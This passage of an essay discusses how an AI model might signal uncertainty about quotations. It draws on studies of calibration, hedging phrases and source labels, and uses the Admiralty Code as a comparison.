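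The method fails when an invented title has an obvious author. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named the same two authors all three times, because they had written a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. An assistant could test the Marsh quotation similarly, by asking in separate sessions when and where she made the remark. But obvious answers would probably be a bigger problem there, since a model may consistently name the newspaper that usually interviews her. Agrawal and colleagues considered their method too expensive for practical use. Computing costs have fallen since, but the extra questions would still slow every answer.

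Asking a model for a percentage takes much less work, but results vary widely between models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. A quarter of the questions asked for an exact word from a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. Each answer's score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so a model that is 90% confident scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model that guesses at random and states 25% confidence averages 0.1875.

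Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than an honest random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, averaged 0.367, and much of its overconfidence came from the questions about exact words. Newer models have replaced most of these. The test also offered only three wrong answers per question, while a model quoting Marsh could produce countless wrong sentences.

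The newest results come from a related task, identifying who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a passage without web access or a list of candidates. On recently published texts, Claude Fable 5.2 stated an average confidence of 17% and was right 27% of the time, so it was underconfident. When it stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. Only 0.3% of its answers named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was the most confident model on average and one of the least accurate.

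Fable 5.2's calibration is poor here but its discrimination is good, which is better than the reverse. A developer can correct the percentages by comparing them with past results, but no correction can make them informative if the model is equally confident about everything. Even so, 87% is below the 90% threshold for a quotation. Recognising the author of a given text may also be easier than recalling what that author once said.

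*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gives reason not to generalise from Fable's result. In its authorship test, five of six frontier models either were more confident when they were wrong or stated confidence that had no useful relation to whether they were right. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so a high percentage mostly reflected which model had answered. A developer that wants to display a model's confidence in quotations therefore has to test whether that confidence tracks accuracy on quotations specifically.

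Testing whether a model's confidence in its quotations is reliable would require many errors and a careful answer key. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) includes a check of claims in biographies, where models gave supported claims an average confidence of 0.92 and contradicted claims 0.83. Only five claims were contradicted, and one of them got at least 0.90, enough to pass the threshold for quoting. On a separate set of questions, automatic scoring had marked some correct answers wrong, for example when the answer and the key differed only as "Hazell" and "James Hazell". Fixing those mistakes made the models look noticeably better calibrated. Anyone testing quotations would first have to decide whether a missing comma counts as an error.

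### Whether the wording matches the doubt

A model may have a usable signal of doubt and still write as though it were certain. Researchers estimate this internal doubt by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers conflict. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses a formula that compares it with the wording of each claim:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

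Decisiveness and internal confidence both run from 0 to 1. If the model quotes Marsh without qualification, its decisiveness is 1. If half of its repeated answers contradict the quotation, its internal confidence is 0.5, and the score is 0.5. If the model had instead written "she may have called it", and readers took that as a decisiveness of 0.5, the score would be 1.

Yona and colleagues argue that developers should match a model's stated confidence to how consistently it gives the same answer, because a model can express its uncertainty even when it can't determine the truth. However, this does little to prevent popular misattributions. A model trained on thousands of pages that credit Einstein with Cameron's remark may name Einstein every time, and so get a perfect score for stating the error confidently.

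Current models often fail to match their wording to their doubt. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether 13 models at least use hedges consistently by their own standards. For each phrase, such as "I think", the study calculated a model's average internal confidence on one set of questions and used it to predict the model's confidence when it used the same phrase on others. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on questions of the same kind and 0.26 on questions of a different kind.

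Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly stable order, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the agreement between Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings on different tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but not much from whether it uses "probably" or "I believe".

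*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a light form of fine-tuning that substantially narrowed the gap between how certain a model sounds and its internal uncertainty. The fine-tuning did not change the model's underlying answers, so if the model consistently makes an error, it will still make it and sound certain.

### Percentages, hedges and labels

Percentages are precise and useful for deciding whether to quote. In studies from before language models, they sometimes helped people judge when to trust a system, according to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), but people can find them hard to interpret and act on. "51%" beside a quotation also doesn't show whether the doubt is about the document, the point or the wording.

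Verbal hedges read more naturally than numbers, but people attach very different probabilities to the same word. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) lists five phrases that people interpret consistently enough for standard scales: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". An assistant could use only those. Models use hedges unevenly, so software should probably choose the phrase from a tested probability instead of leaving the choice to the model.

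A hedge is most useful next to the part that is in doubt. "Marsh opposed rent control, though I'm not sure of her exact words" gives the reader a usable fact and a specific thing to check. Putting "I may be mistaken" in front of the whole sentence casts equal doubt on every part of it.

Labels such as "read in the cited page" and "recalled from training" tell readers how the assistant got the words. Software should assign them from its record of which pages it opened, because a model's account of its own sources is unreliable. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six Gemma and Llama models pairs of words. The user supplied the second word in some pairs and the model made it up in others, and later in the conversation the model had to say which was which. Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 76% of the user's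 words but only 38% of their own, which is worse than guessing. Their confidence did not predict whether they were right. The models are small or old by current standards, but an assistant that made the same error could attribute a quotation it had invented to the user or a web page.

Each label has a weakness. "Recalled from training" would apply to both the Gettysburg Address and a remark the model has just made up, so it needs a probability or a hedge. "Read in the cited page" would have been accurate for the shopkeeper's words that an assistant credited to Councillor Reed, because the words were on the page even though the assistant named the wrong speaker. No known study has tested either label on readers.

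For Marsh, the options could look like this:

| What the assistant has | What it could write |
|---|---|
| Her words on a page it has opened, with the speaker confirmed | In a 2014 interview, Marsh called rent control "a tax on newcomers". |
| A page that supports the point but not the wording | Marsh argued in a 2014 interview that rent control makes newcomers pay more. |
| No page, but a tested probability above the threshold for a paraphrase | Marsh has probably argued that rent control makes newcomers pay more. This is from memory, and I haven't checked it. |
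| No page and a lower probability | I don't know what Marsh has said about rent control. |

### Separate ratings in intelligence work

Intelligence officers have long tried to judge the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of its information. Under the Admiralty Code, which dates from the 1940s, they rate the source with a letter and the information with a number. A3 means a completely reliable source and a possibly true claim.

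An assistant could copy the separation but not the ratings, because a source's reliability is also different from confidence about where a statement came from. It can be certain that an unreliable blog published a claim and very unsure whether a reliable newspaper did.

People also find the two ratings hard to keep apart. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) draws on findings that officers give more weight to credibility than to reliability. In later experiments with 74 analysts and 175 other people, however, trust depended more on the source's reliability. Participants also judged the same item less consistently when one rating was high and the other low. The tobacco testimony has this mix of ratings, so an assistant would do better to write a plain sentence, such as "The executives did testify to this, and it is false," than to display a code.

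### Objections to hedging

Hedges inside an answer affect readers, even if readers may ignore a standard disclaimer. *U-Lens* (2026) cites experiments in which these hedges changed people's trust, their agreement with the model and their decisions.

Marking uncertainty does not always help readers. In the experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertain words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more, but did not make them better at finding its errors. Marking uncertain relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer searches, apparently because they relied on the markings instead of checking. If an assistant flags some quotations, readers may assume that it has verified the rest, so it should flag every quotation whose words software has not found in the source.

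A more serious objection is that hedging shifts the blame to the reader. A developer could let its model guess freely, add "possibly" to each guess and blame any harm on readers who didn't check. Yona and colleagues nearly invite this by proposing to count only confident errors as hallucinations and to treat hedged errors as hypotheses. That may be fair to a reader who wants a lead, but it isn't fair to Marsh. "Marsh may have admitted falsifying her data" damages her even if every reader notices the "may", and some will drop it when they repeat the claim.

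The assistant should therefore make the claim only if the probability passes the threshold, with or without a hedge. A hedge is also a poor excuse when a text search could have settled the question. Marsh still has an interest in not being misquoted, whatever courts decide about disclaimers.

The last objection is that caution withholds true quotations, and it does. The Marsh quotation is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so a rule that blocks all such quotations would suppress more genuine ones than false ones. A historian might reasonably prefer to see the words and check them. Withholding quotations also helps powerful people whose past remarks embarrass them.

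The assistant can give the historian much of what they need without quoting Marsh directly. "Marsh may have discussed rent control in a newspaper interview around 2014" gives them something to search for, and nobody can paste it into an article as her words. If the interview is online, the assistant should look for it, which removes most of the conflict between caution and usefulness. If it exists only in a library's bound newspapers, the assistant will sometimes withhold an accurate quotation.
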